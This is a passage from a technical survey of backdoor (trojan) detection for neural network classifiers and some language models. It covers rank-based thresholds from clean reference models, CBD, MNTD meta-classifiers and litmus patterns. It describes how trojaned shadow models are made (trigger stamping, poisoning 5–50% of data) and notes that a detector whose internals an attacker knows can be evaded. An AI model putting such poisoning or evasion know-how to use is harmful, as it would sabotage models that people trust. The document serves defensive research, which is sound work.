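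The repair must also preserve natural features. If it changes how the copy recognises a class, a natural trigger for that class may stop working on the copy and cause a false alarm. The two-point limit on lost accuracy offers little protection, because it would allow one class to lose 20 points in a model with ten equally common classes. Comparing each class's accuracy before and after repair would be a better check.

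Indirect evidence suggests that natural triggers survive fine-tuning. Most of the natural triggers that Tao and colleagues built also worked in separately trained networks, and a fine-tuned copy should resemble the original more closely than those networks did. But Lukas and Kerschbaum did not test their method against natural backdoors, so nobody has measured how often it correctly dismisses them.

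Too little trusted data makes both problems more likely. When Lukas and Kerschbaum used 1% of ImageNet, or about 12 pictures per class, the patch still worked 20% of the time after repair, the faint overlay 44% and the partly hidden patch 48%. With 2.5%, or about 31 pictures per class, all three fell to 5% or less. For comparison, 1% of CIFAR-10 is 50 pictures per class. A buyer with only a handful of pictures per class could still run Neural Cleanse, but probably couldn't make a reliable repaired copy, because the fine-tuning might fit those few pictures and damage other features.

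### Fine-tuning as a check on a trigger already found

A scanner can also find a trigger first and then test it on the repaired copy. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a customer who orders the same model from two independent providers. It searches for a pattern that makes the two models' internal representations differ as much as possible, then fine-tunes both models on 10% of the clean data. It reports a backdoor in a model if fine-tuning lowers the pattern's success rate on it by more than 20 percentage points.

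In this experiment on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the search alone had a false-positive rate of 10% with ResNet-18 and 20% with VGG16. Adding the fine-tuning check reduced both rates to zero, and the detection rate stayed at 100%.

In a larger test, Wang, Liang and colleagues used 20 clean and 20 trojaned ResNet-18 models for each of six combinations of dataset and attack. The false-positive rate was zero for five combinations and 5% for the sixth. Zero false positives among 20 models is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, but the results suggest that most of the misleading patterns remained after fine-tuning.

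The cutoff of 20 points is simple to apply, but a natural trigger that drops from 95% to 70% would exceed it. How often this happens depends on how long and how strongly the defender fine-tunes the model, so a cutoff that suits one repair procedure may not suit another.

### A separate clean model as the reference

A repaired copy can inherit the backdoor, a risk the defender avoids by training a separate model from scratch on trusted data. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a clean model to estimate which parts of a picture matter for ordinary recognition.

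The scanner first adds a pattern that pushes each picture out of its original class and toward any other class, then counts which classes the model predicts instead. For each original class, a clustering algorithm splits these counts into two groups to find suspicious pairs of classes. The clean reference model is not used to choose these pairs. Because the algorithm always looks for two groups, it can flag a pair even when the scanned model has no backdoor.

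The clean model comes in at the next step, when the scanner slightly alters a picture in different places and measures how much each model's output changes:

change in the suspect model − change in the clean model

Suppose altering the eyes in a face changes the outputs of the original model and its repaired copy by 0.9 and 0.8, while altering a corner of the image changes them by 0.5 and 0.1. The differences are 0.1 for the eyes and 0.4 for the corner, so the corner looks more like the site of a trigger. The scanner keeps the places whose differences fall in a middle range and repeats the trigger search there.

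For a patch trigger in GTSRB models, this step raised the share of target classes detected from 83% to 98% and accuracy across classes from 96% to 98%. For a striped trigger that covered the whole picture, accuracy rose from 95% to 97%, but the share of target classes detected fell from 85% to 83%. Sun and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate for clean models. Accuracy across classes cannot replace that rate, because a 2% error rate on 43 classes is almost one wrong class per model.

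Sun and colleagues ran the scanner on clean models for digits, traffic signs and faces, and found natural triggers in all three, with success rates of 81%, 74% and 90%. They treat these triggers as weaknesses to repair, and retraining reduced all three rates to below 0.3%. The subtraction therefore did not filter out natural triggers, although a buyer looking only for sabotage would want it to. A small clean model may not have learned the same shortcuts as the suspect model.

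Two other recent methods avoid repairing a copy. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* repeats the training instead, partly because techniques that remove backdoors blindly often make a model less accurate. Yang and colleagues work within the suspect model. They observe that a target class's statistic reflects both the trigger and the class's own features, while other classes' statistics reflect only their own features. Suppressing the contribution of the class's own features would leave mainly the trigger's, without requiring a copy that has lost only the backdoor.

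## Setting the threshold from a set of clean models

A defender can set the threshold by measuring how clean models for the same task score on the scanner. The defender obtains or trains n such models and scans each one with the same settings and clean images used for the suspect model. The defender records one score per model, such as the highest anomaly index among its labels, and sets the threshold near the top of the n scores.

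Setting the threshold from clean models removes some of the guesswork in the outlier tests. Each reference score is already the most extreme value among a model's labels, so the cutoff needs no separate correction for the number of classes, and the scores don't have to follow a normal or Gamma distribution. Natural triggers also matter less, because a class that is easy to imitate will tend to raise the scores of both the reference models and the suspect model.

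If the cutoff is set at the highest score among ten clean reference models, it would flag another clean model of the same kind about 9% of the time on average, regardless of how the scores are distributed.

### The rank rule

The 9% comes from counting. Suppose the suspect is clean and exchangeable with the n references, which means that its score is as likely as any of theirs to be the highest, the second highest and so on. If α is the false-positive rate the defender will accept, the cutoff is the k-th smallest reference score, where

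k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Among all n + 1 scores, the suspect's is equally likely to take any position. It exceeds the cutoff only in positions k + 1 to n + 1, so

chance of a false alarm = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Ties between scores can only lower this chance.

With 19 references and an α of 5%, k is 19, so the cutoff is the highest reference score and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. With 18 references, k is still 19, but there is no nineteenth score to use as the cutoff. A defender with 10 references cannot guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/11, or 9.1%. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% requires 99 references, and the 0.5% in the earlier repository example would require 199.

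Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the same rule in the form of a p-value. With high scores as the suspicious ones, it is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the suspect's) / (n + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A suspect that scores ten times as high as every reference gets the same p-value as one that barely exceeds them all, so the score is worth checking too. The guarantee also covers only clean suspects, so the defender can't use it to estimate what share of trojaned models will exceed the cutoff.

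### The rate from one particular reference set

The 5% is an average over all the reference sets a defender might have drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that this may not satisfy someone who wants to test many cases with a single set, because an "unlucky" set gives too many false alarms every time it is used.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate when the cutoff is the highest reference score. The actual false-positive rate exceeds q only if all n references fall in the lower 1 − q of the distribution of clean scores, which has probability (1 − q)^n. For 19 references and a q of 10%, that is 0.9^19, or about 14%. More generally, if the cutoff is the kth-lowest reference score, the actual rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k.

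| Clean references | Cutoff | Average false-positive rate | Chance that the actual rate exceeds 10% | Rate exceeded by one reference set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | highest score | 9.1% | 35% | 26% |
| 19 | highest score | 5.0% | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | highest score | 1.7% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 99 | fifth-highest score | 5.0% | 2.5% | 9% |

A platform that screens 1,000 clean models with 19 references should expect 50 false alarms, but one such platform in 20 would get more than 145. A defender who wants 95% confidence that the actual false-alarm rate is at most 5% needs 59 references and has to set the cutoff at the highest reference score. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 1.7%, but the scanner will miss more trojaned models because the cutoff is higher.

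Large reference sets are easier to collect when the detector checks inputs instead of models. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of threshold to check each action of an AI agent that operates a computer screen. Its target false-positive rate is 1%, which requires at least 99 clean actions, while a scanner that checks whole models would need 99 clean models for the same rate.

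### A baseline for each class

With several clean models, the defender can also learn what is normal for each class. For class c, the comparison is

z(c) = (average norm of c in the clean models − norm of c in the suspect) / standard deviation of c's norm in the clean models

In the ten-label example, the scanner wrongly flagged an easy class with a norm of 33. Suppose this class has an average norm of 34 in the clean references, with a standard deviation of 3. A norm of 33 is then a third of a standard deviation below average, so the scanner would no longer flag the class. It would still flag a backdoor that lowered the norm to 20, which is 4.7 standard deviations below average. Unlike the anomaly index, this baseline also works for two-class models.

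A model's score can be its largest z across the classes, with the rank rule setting the cutoff. For the guarantee to hold, the references used to compute the averages should not also be used to set the cutoff. Each of them has pulled the averages towards its own norms, so its z values will be too close to zero. Kou and colleagues split their clean data this way. The standard deviations are also uncertain when there are few references. With ten references and normally distributed norms, a clean class has a z above 2 about 4.5% of the time, compared with 2.3% if the true average and spread were known.

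This example doesn't describe a published trigger scanner, but two detectors that examine weights do something similar. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* measures how strongly fine-tuning changed a language model's response to each token, or word piece, in its vocabulary. The raw measurements mostly reflect the base model, so even those of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's value with its mean and standard deviation across pairs of clean fine-tunes. In a test on three trojaned models, it identified part of the trigger in all three with this step and in none without it.

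The method also sets a minimum for the standard deviations, so that a token doesn't look suspicious merely because a few clean models happened to give similar values for it.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, a detector for image classifiers that computes a score for each class from the weights and biases of the network's last layer. It flags a model if the pattern of scores across classes differs too much from the average pattern in clean models, so a class that always scores high doesn't cause an alarm by itself. But because the comparison uses only the average, it makes no allowance for classes whose scores vary a lot between clean models.

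DFBScanner flagged 16 of 382 clean models (4.2%) and caught 97% of 4,320 trojaned ones. Yu and colleagues used both clean and trojaned models to choose the features and thresholds for each network design and dataset, so these results depend on more than clean references.

### CBD, a detector with a guarantee

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) builds a complete detector around a rank-based threshold. The defender has a small set of clean images but no good clean model, so they train weak clean models, called shadow models, on those images to serve as references.

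CBD tests a model with noisy pictures instead of inverting triggers. It takes one picture from each class, makes 1,024 copies of it with random noise added, and records the share of copies the model assigns to each class. It then averages these shares over the pictures and takes the largest, which the paper calls the local dominant probability.

Suppose a clean model has four classes, and it assigns 88% of each picture's noisy copies to the picture's own class and 4% to each of the others. Every class then has an average share of 25%, so the score is 0.25, the lowest possible value. In a trojaned model, every picture lies close to the target class, because a small trigger is enough to move it there. If the model assigns 40% of the noisy copies from the other three classes to the target class, along with all the copies from the target class itself, the score is (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4, or 0.55.

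The defender computes this score for N shadow models with the same architecture as the suspect. Because these models have little training data, a few may have very high scores, which would push the cutoff up and hide real backdoors. CBD therefore lets the defender treat the m highest shadow scores as outliers. If r is the number of shadow models that score below the suspect, the p-value is

q = 1 − (1 + min(r, N − m)) / (N − m + 1)

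and the detector raises an alarm if q is at most α, usually 0.05.

With 100 shadow models and no outliers, the suspect has to exceed the 95th-smallest score. The rank rule above would use the 96th, so CBD's average false-positive rate can be slightly higher, at 6/101 or 5.9%. In general, the upper limit on the average is

(m + l + 1) / (N + 1), where l is α(N − m + 1) rounded down

Excluding scores as outliers raises this limit quickly. If 20 of 100 scores are excluded, the limit is 25/101, or 24.8%, although the nominal level is still 5%.

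The limit holds as long as the shadow models tend to score at least as high as a well-trained clean suspect, even if they aren't exchangeable with it. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is usually true because a poorly trained model puts its class boundaries in worse places, so noise moves more pictures into a wrong class. They prove a version of this for a simplified two-class problem, and the shadow models tended to score higher on all four of their datasets. Higher shadow scores make false alarms rarer but let more backdoors go undetected.

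CBD also guarantees detection for some attacks. Let S be the cutoff score, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and π the lowest share of noisy copies that still go to the target class after the attacker has added the trigger to a picture. CBD is certain to detect the backdoor if

trigger size < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − S) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

The trigger size is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With a σ of 1, an S of 0.3 and a π of 0.9, the limit is 0.52 + 1.28, or 1.8. If π is 0.5, the limit drops to 0.52. The guarantee therefore covers small triggers that work reliably under noise. A user can't check whether a particular suspect model meets the condition without the trigger.

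### Results on four datasets

To test the guarantee, Xiang and colleagues trained 50 trojaned and 50 clean models on each of four datasets, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). They used 100 shadow models per dataset, except for TinyImageNet, where they used 50. The triggers were faint random patterns with a size of at most 0.75.

| Data | Classes | Trojaned models detected | Detection guaranteed | Clean models flagged |
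|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 43 | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN | 10 | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 72% | 40% | 10% |

CBD detected every backdoor that met the condition, as the theory requires. The rates are the best among several noise levels and outlier allowances, so someone who chooses these settings in advance may do worse.

A second test is closer to practical use because the researchers chose the noise level from the shadow models alone. It covered three common types of trigger, with 20 trojaned models for each type on each dataset. The clean models' results come in steps of five percentage points, which suggests 20 clean models per dataset.

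| Shadow scores set aside, of 100 | Upper limit on average false-positive rate | Clean GTSRB and SVHN models flagged | Clean CIFAR-10 models flagged | Trojaned models detected, all three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 0% | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 0% | 25% | 89% |

Neural Cleanse flagged 20% of the clean models for GTSRB, 40% for SVHN and 20% for CIFAR-10, and detected 68% of the trojaned models. CBD, with no scores set aside, flagged fewer clean models and detected more trojaned ones.

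The outlier allowance didn't increase false positives on GTSRB and SVHN, but it increased them a lot on CIFAR-10, where the rates were close to the theoretical limits. An appendix describes a way to choose the allowance from the data, using the MAD of the shadow scores to find unusually high ones. For CIFAR-10, this would set aside 1% of the scores instead of 10% or 20%, and the limit on the average false-positive rate would be 6.9%.

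Cutting the number of shadow models from 100 to 10 hardly changed the results in this test. With 20% of the scores set aside, CBD still flagged no clean GTSRB or SVHN models and 25% of the clean CIFAR-10 models. Ten references are still too few for a strict threshold, because setting aside two of the ten scores raises the limit on the false positive rate to 3/11, or 27%.

The researchers also checked how much the false-positive rate varies between reference sets. They trained 300 shadow models on GTSRB, drew 25, 50 or 100 of them at random to set the cutoff, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this 500 times. The rates stayed within the predicted distribution, and the highest rates fell as the reference set grew. With no scores set aside, the formula predicts that one set in 20 will have a rate above 18% with 25 shadow models and above 10% with 100.

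CBD assumes a single trigger and target class, and it doesn't detect WaNet, an attack that subtly distorts each picture in a different way. Xiang and colleagues reply that such triggers are fragile. When they classified each input by a majority vote over noisy copies, WaNet's success rate dropped quickly while accuracy on clean pictures barely changed.

### How much the references can differ from the suspect

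In the CBD experiments, using references with less training data than the suspect led to fewer false alarms but also fewer detections. Training the CIFAR-10 shadow models on only 100 pictures per class, with 20 scores set aside, reduced the share of clean models flagged from 25% to 0 and the detection rate for small square triggers from 75% to 35%. The suspects were the same, so the change came from the references.

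Class imbalance had no clear effect on CBD's score for clean models. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 clean SVHN models on balanced data and 20 on data with 4,400 extra images of one class. The average scores were 0.445 and 0.429, respectively, a difference well within chance. Class imbalance might still affect trigger norms.

Network design seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues' clean traffic-sign model had an anomaly index below 2, but six of the ten clean MobileNets that Tian and colleagues trained on the same dataset scored above 2. If a defender used 19 references of the first design and all scored below 2, the cutoff would also be below 2. It would flag at least six of the ten MobileNets, although the defender had aimed to flag only 5% of clean models.

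When Yu and colleagues compared detectors on 12 network designs, the fixed thresholds of Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and a detector that examines average weights were no longer the best when the combination of design and dataset changed, so they tuned the thresholds again for each combination. Neural Cleanse still flagged 29 of 210 clean models (14%) and detected only 45% of the trojaned ones. Many of the trojaned models had triggers that Neural Cleanse doesn't search for, which a better threshold can't fix.

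In the same comparison, BARBIE, a detector that learns its boundary from clean models, wrongly flagged 59% of the 210 clean models. Yu and colleagues suspect that separately trained clean models varied more than the boundary allowed. If so, a cutoff at a high rank among similar models should have done better, because it would have reflected that variation.

Training settings can matter even when the design and data stay the same. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the scanner raised false alarms on two of six clean language models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. A lower learning rate makes each training step change the weights less, so the difference between such a model and an ordinary reference is unusual even without a backdoor.

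Rescaling the weight changes to the median size in clean models removed the false alarms, and the method still detected every trojaned model in the test. Rescaling also reduced the score of a model trained at twice the usual learning rate from 23 times the threshold to 11 times. This worked because the researchers knew which setting had changed and could remove its effect. A supplier may not disclose the learning rate, and other differences may not be as simple to correct.

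Adversarial training may be one of the training settings that affect the cutoff, because it was linked to the clean models that most TrojAI teams misjudged. Reference models trained without it could therefore give the wrong cutoff. Before relying on the threshold, a defender can check for this problem by scanning a few clean models trained with other plausible settings.

Some detectors use a single clean reference. *EntropyScan* (2026), a detector for models that process both images and text, compares the suspect's attention patterns with those of one clean model, such as the original base model, and applies a fixed threshold of 0.8. With one reference, a detector can measure how scores vary between inputs but not between clean models. By the rank rule, a cutoff at a single reference's score would flag half of all clean suspects on average. The threshold for one of the language models in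 the fine-tuning study is also based on a single held-out clean model.

### A threshold from ten clean and ten trojaned models

Some researchers look for a gap between clean and trojaned models and put the threshold there. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models used as classifiers, for example to decide whether a film review is positive. For each class, its detector searches for a phrase that makes the model choose that class with high confidence, while penalising words that naturally suggest that class. If the model has at least five classes, the detector calculates a p-value from the model's other classes, as MM-BD does. If it has fewer, the detector flags the model when the highest average confidence margin exceeds a threshold τ.

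To illustrate the choice of τ, Li and colleagues plotted 10 clean and 10 trojaned versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, all trained to classify film reviews. The two groups were clearly separate, so a range of thresholds would have classified all 20 models correctly. Li and colleagues used 0.9 in their experiments.

At that threshold, the version of the detector that searches for actual words flagged 3 of 40 clean film-review models (ten from each of four language models), and a faster version flagged 4. Both flagged one of the ten clean Qwen3-0.6B models, the kind used in the illustration, so either 0.9 lies outside the range that separated the groups there or the experiment used different models. False positive rates of 7.5% and 10% are unsurprising for a threshold chosen after looking at ten clean models, since even a cutoff at the highest of ten clean scores guarantees a rate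 no better than 9.1%.

Li and colleagues assume that a real defender has no clean models for the task and so could not repeat the illustration. To choose the detector's other settings, they make ten copies of the suspect and train them further on clean data, then make ten more and plant a known backdoor in each. They pick the settings that best detect the known backdoor while keeping the false-positive rate below 10%, but they don't use the copies to choose τ. If the suspect already has a backdoor, the "clean" copies may have it too, as can happen with the repaired copies in the previous section.

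*CLIP-Inspector* has a default cutoff of 2 standard deviations but recommends fitting a threshold when labelled models are available. The fitted threshold maximizes Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A user should apply it only to models with the same number of classes and amount of trigger-search data as the labelled models.

Youden's J does not account for how rare trojaned models are. A threshold that catches 95% of trojaned models and flags 10% of clean ones has a J of 0.85, and one that catches 80% and flags no clean ones has a J of 0.80. The first threshold has the higher J, but in a repository with 10 trojaned models among 1,000, it would raise 99 false alarms to catch one or two more trojaned models.

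Thresholds in published comparisons often depend on labelled models as well. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) sets the thresholds of ABS and K-Arm, another trigger scanner, so that each has a 5% false-positive rate across the paper's tests. Xiang and colleagues do the same for K-Arm on each dataset. This is a fair way to compare detection rates, but the 5% was chosen in advance and doesn't show how often the scanners would raise false alarms outside those tests.

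### Why not use the clean model instead?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) object to relying on clean models in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*. Most of the detectors they review need known clean models to choose settings or train a classifier, but they argue that a defender who has a clean model for the task could use that model instead of the suspect one. *CSO-LLM* repeats the objection. Xiang and colleagues had earlier made a narrower version that applies only to clean models with high accuracy.

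The objection is strongest when the references are exchangeable with a clean suspect, which is also when the rank rule works best. Such references have the same architecture, data and training as the suspect, so they should be about as accurate. A buyer who owns 19 of them has little reason to buy another.

Weaker references avoid this objection but give a less exact threshold. CBD's shadow models for CIFAR-10 were trained on at most 5,000 images, compared with 50,000 for the suspect models in the second test. The shadow models are poor substitutes for the product, but their scores limited false alarms because the scores erred on the high side. That result is specific to CBD's score, so anyone calibrating a trigger scanner would have to establish the direction of error separately for trigger norms.

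Clean reference models can help set a threshold even if they are useless for the buyer's task. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, five clean fine-tunes of the same base model were enough for the per-token baseline, even when they were trained on a task unrelated to the suspect's. A company could make these from a public base model without having the data to build the product.

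The objection doesn't apply to someone who has to judge other people's models. A model-sharing platform must decide whether to host each upload, and having its own clean classifier doesn't settle that. The platform can also reuse its shadow models' scores for later suspects in the same domain, so the same computation serves many scans. On one graphics card, training and scoring 100 GTSRB shadow models for CBD takes about 80 minutes. For TinyImageNet, 50 shadow models take about 35 hours. A platform whose uploads differ in architecture and training would need a separate reference set for each common combination, or evidence that one set works for several.

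## Detectors trained on clean and trojaned shadow models

Clean reference models help a defender set a threshold, but the defender still has to choose what to measure, such as trigger norms or responses to noisy pictures. With enough computing power, the defender can also learn what to measure from examples, by collecting many models, some clean and some deliberately trojaned, and training a second classifier to tell them apart. This meta-classifier takes a whole model, or measurements of one, as input and gives high scores to models that resemble the trojaned examples.

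Known trojaned models are rare, so the defender usually has to train some as examples. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do this without knowing the attack in advance. With its method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), the defender needs a small set of clean data for the same task and must be able to send pictures to the suspect model and see its output probabilities. The defender doesn't need access to the model's parameters or training data.

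### Making the shadow models

The defender trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models. The clean ones differ only in their random starting parameters. For each trojaned one, a program draws a new attack at random, a procedure that Xu and colleagues call jumbo learning. The attack consists of a mask m, a pattern t, a transparency α, a target label and the share of the data to poison. The program stamps a picture x as follows:

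x' = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

This is the stamping formula from Neural Cleanse, except that a share α of the original shows through the pattern. If a pixel's brightness is 0.2 and the pattern's is 1, the stamped pixel's brightness is 1 when α is 0 and 0.28 when α is 0.9.

For pictures, 80% of the attacks use a square of random colours, between 2 by 2 and 5 by 5 pixels, in a random place. A quarter of these squares are opaque, and the rest have an α between 0.5 and 0.8. The other 20% of attacks spread faint noise over the whole picture, with an α between 0.8 and 0.95. The program copies 5% to 50% of the clean pictures, stamps the trigger on the copies, gives them the target label, and trains a model on the clean data and the copies together.

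In the experiments, the defender had 2% of the original training data (1,000 images for CIFAR-10) and the attacker had 50%. The clean CIFAR-10 shadow models therefore reached 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the clean models under inspection. Like CBD's shadow models, they are too weak to replace the suspect model.

### Ten queries for every model

The meta-classifier needs the same number of measurements from each model. Raw parameters are awkward measurements because, as *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) notes, reordering a network's hidden neurons changes its weights but not its response to any given input.

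MNTD therefore shows every model the same ten query pictures and joins the output probabilities into one vector:

R(X) = [f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(x₁₀)]

Here X is the set of queries and f(x₁) is the model's list of class probabilities for the first query. A CIFAR-10 model has ten classes, so ten queries produce a vector of 100 numbers. The meta-classifier, a two-layer neural network, turns this vector into a score.

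The choice of queries matters because a trojaned model responds to most pictures much as a clean one does. Xu and colleagues therefore optimise the queries together with the meta-classifier's parameters θ:

minimise over X and θ: the sum over all shadow models i of L(META(Rᵢ(X); θ), bᵢ)

The label bᵢ is 1 for a trojaned shadow model and 0 for a clean one. The loss L is cross-entropy.

The queries start as random noise. At each step, the program runs them through a shadow model, passes the resulting vector to the meta-classifier and compares the score with the label. It then works backwards to find how a small change in each query pixel and each meta-classifier parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts both to reduce it. This requires access to the shadow models' internals, which the defender has because they made those models. The defender only has to run the ten finished queries through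 the suspect model.

Without this tuning, the AUC fell by as much as 30%. On MNIST, the tuned queries concentrated on small local patterns. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because most of the trojaned shadow models had small local triggers.

Researchers now use learned queries to study other properties of networks. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) presents the same 256 learned probes to every MNIST-trained transformer it examines. Some probes are images, and others are sequences of vectors that enter the network at a later stage.

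### Training on clean models only

Xu and colleagues also trained a one-class version, which learns from clean shadow models alone. It has the same kind of queries and meta-classifier but a different objective:

minimise over X, θ and ρ: ½·size(θ) + (1/ν)·average of max(0, ρ − META(R(X); θ)) − ρ

In this version, a high score means that a model resembles the clean ones, and clean models should score above the threshold ρ. The first term keeps the parameters small. The middle term adds a penalty for each clean model that scores below ρ, and ν controls the size of that penalty. The last term pushes ρ up. A suspect that scores below ρ looks unlike the clean models and is therefore suspicious.

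Like the rank-based thresholds of the previous section, the one-class version relies only on clean models. But it also has to learn what to measure, without any examples of trojaned models.

### Results

For each type of attack, Xu and colleagues tested the detectors on 256 trojaned and 256 clean models. They ensured that no attack setting in the test models also occurred in the shadow models. The table gives the AUC for five tasks. A patch trigger changes part of the input, and a blended trigger faintly covers all of it. The electricity models distinguish households from businesses by their consumption.

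| Task | Trigger | Neural Cleanse | MNTD, clean models only | MNTD, clean and trojaned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Patch | 0.92 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| MNIST | Blended | 0.90 | 0.50 or less | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Spoken commands | Patch | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Spoken commands | Blended | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Electricity use | Patch | not applicable | 0.94 | 0.98 |
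| Electricity use | Blended | not applicable | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | Added words | not applicable | 0.50 or less | 0.89 |

The two-class version was at least as good as the other two on every task. Another detector did better on film reviews, with an AUC of 0.96, but it needs the suspect model's training data.

The low CIFAR-10 results for Neural Cleanse are surprising because, in tests by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, most versions of it were good at detecting backdoors that worked on every class except the target. Xu and colleagues reimplemented the scanner and tested it on much less accurate models, and either could explain part of the difference. The gap of 0.54 to 0.92 may therefore exaggerate the advantage of a trained detector.

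A detector with an AUC of 0.92 still makes many errors. If clean and trojaned scores followed bell curves with equal spread, a cutoff that flags 5% of clean models would catch about 63% of the trojaned ones. At the same false-positive rate, the one-class version, with an AUC of 0.64, would catch about 13%.

MNTD does almost all its computation before the first inspection. For MNIST, training all the shadow models and the meta-classifier took about 14 hours on one graphics card. Inspecting each suspect model then took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse, so MNTD takes less time overall after about 860 models. The preparation is worthwhile for a model-sharing platform but not for a buyer with a single model. A smaller set of 128 clean and 128 trojaned shadow models also gave good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although using more models improved the results.

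### What the trojaned examples add

The meta-classifier learns from trojaned examples which departures from clean behaviour indicate a backdoor. Suppose a detector reads 100 outputs from each model, and in clean models these outputs are independent and normally distributed. Suppose also that a backdoor raises one output by three standard deviations and leaves the other 99 unchanged.

A detector trained only on clean models has no basis for weighting this output more than the others. It might measure each output's distance from its average in standard deviations, then add up the squares. Clean models would score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 14, and trojaned models would average 109. Ordinary variation in the other outputs would largely hide the backdoor, so the AUC would be about 0.67. A detector that has learned from trojaned examples to flag a high value in this output would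 have an AUC of 0.98.

Real backdoors differ in their triggers and target labels, so they don't all affect the same output. The meta-classifier has to learn a rule that covers many of them, which is one reason to train it on thousands of varied attacks.

Trojaned examples can also make the detector less sensitive to harmless differences. The clean CIFAR-10 models under inspection were much more accurate than the shadow models, and a one-class detector could wrongly flag them as backdoored for that reason. In the two-class version, both groups of shadow models have little training data and poor accuracy, so the meta-classifier is less likely to use accuracy to tell them apart. This might explain some of the one-class version's failures, which Xu and colleagues leave to future work.

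The same reasoning applies to natural triggers. Tao and colleagues found that many natural triggers work on several models trained on the same data, so clean shadow models will probably share some of the suspect model's triggers. Since these triggers would also affect models labelled clean, a meta-classifier could learn to disregard their effects. But the MNTD experiments did not test this, and shadow models trained on 2% of the data may not learn the same shortcuts as the suspect.

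### Attacks and data outside the training set

A detector that learns from simulated attacks may miss other kinds of attack. Xu and colleagues tested this by training 256 models for each of several attacks that their random attack generator could not produce.

Five of the new triggers had shapes such as an apple, a heart or a watermark and changed far more pixels than the small squares did. The AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on MNIST and between 0.89 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10.

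In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model classify inputs from each class as the next class, instead of assigning them all to one target label. Against this attack, MNTD had an AUC of 0.99 or higher on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the electricity data. Neural Cleanse was close to chance on the two image datasets, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52, because it looks for one class that is easier to reach than the others.

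MNTD also detected backdoors that an attacker adds to a finished model by retraining it on reconstructed inputs, with an AUC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10. For latent backdoors, which stay inactive until a user fine-tunes the model for a new task, MNTD's AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for Neural Cleanse.

To test the meta-classifier on network designs it had not seen, Xu and colleagues used six designs that distinguish dogs from cats. They trained it on five of them, with 64 shadow models each, and tested it on the sixth. The defender had 10% of the training data instead of 2%. Depending on which design was held out, the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 on this two-class task, where the anomaly index always fails. Each AUC comes from only 16 clean and 16 trojaned models and has a margin of error of about ±0.14, so the differences between designs could be due to chance.

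A defender without data from the original source can use a substitute dataset. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues picked ten similar classes from TinyImageNet, such as rockets for aeroplanes and camels for horses. Shadow models trained on these pictures had an accuracy of only 34% on CIFAR-10, but the detector trained on those models had an AUC of 0.83 for patch triggers and 0.94 for blended triggers. For MNIST, using a different set of handwritten digits gave an AUC of 0.99 or higher.

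An attacker who knew the queries and the meta-classifier's parameters could always evade plain MNTD. A version that chooses the meta-classifier's parameters at random and tunes only the queries kept an AUC of 0.76 to 0.97 against the same approach.

### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, proposed a very similar detector in the same year. They named their learned queries after litmus paper, which changes colour in acid. The detector feeds up to ten patterns to a network and joins its raw output scores, the values from which the network computes its class probabilities. A simple classifier h then decides whether the network is trojaned. With M patterns z₁ to z_M, the objective is

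minimise over z and h: the sum over networks n of L(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ · the sum over patterns of R(z)

where cₙ is the network's label, clean or trojaned. R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patterns. During training, the researchers randomly switch off parts of the networks so that the patterns don't become too closely fitted to one design.

Kolouri and colleagues' detector differs from MNTD mainly in its training examples. They trained accurate networks instead of weak ones and used 20 hand-made triggers instead of randomly generated attacks. They trained 1,800 networks for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10, 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, and 2,000 for each of two network architectures on GTSRB. Half the networks in each set had a backdoor, and each backdoor affected images from only one source class.

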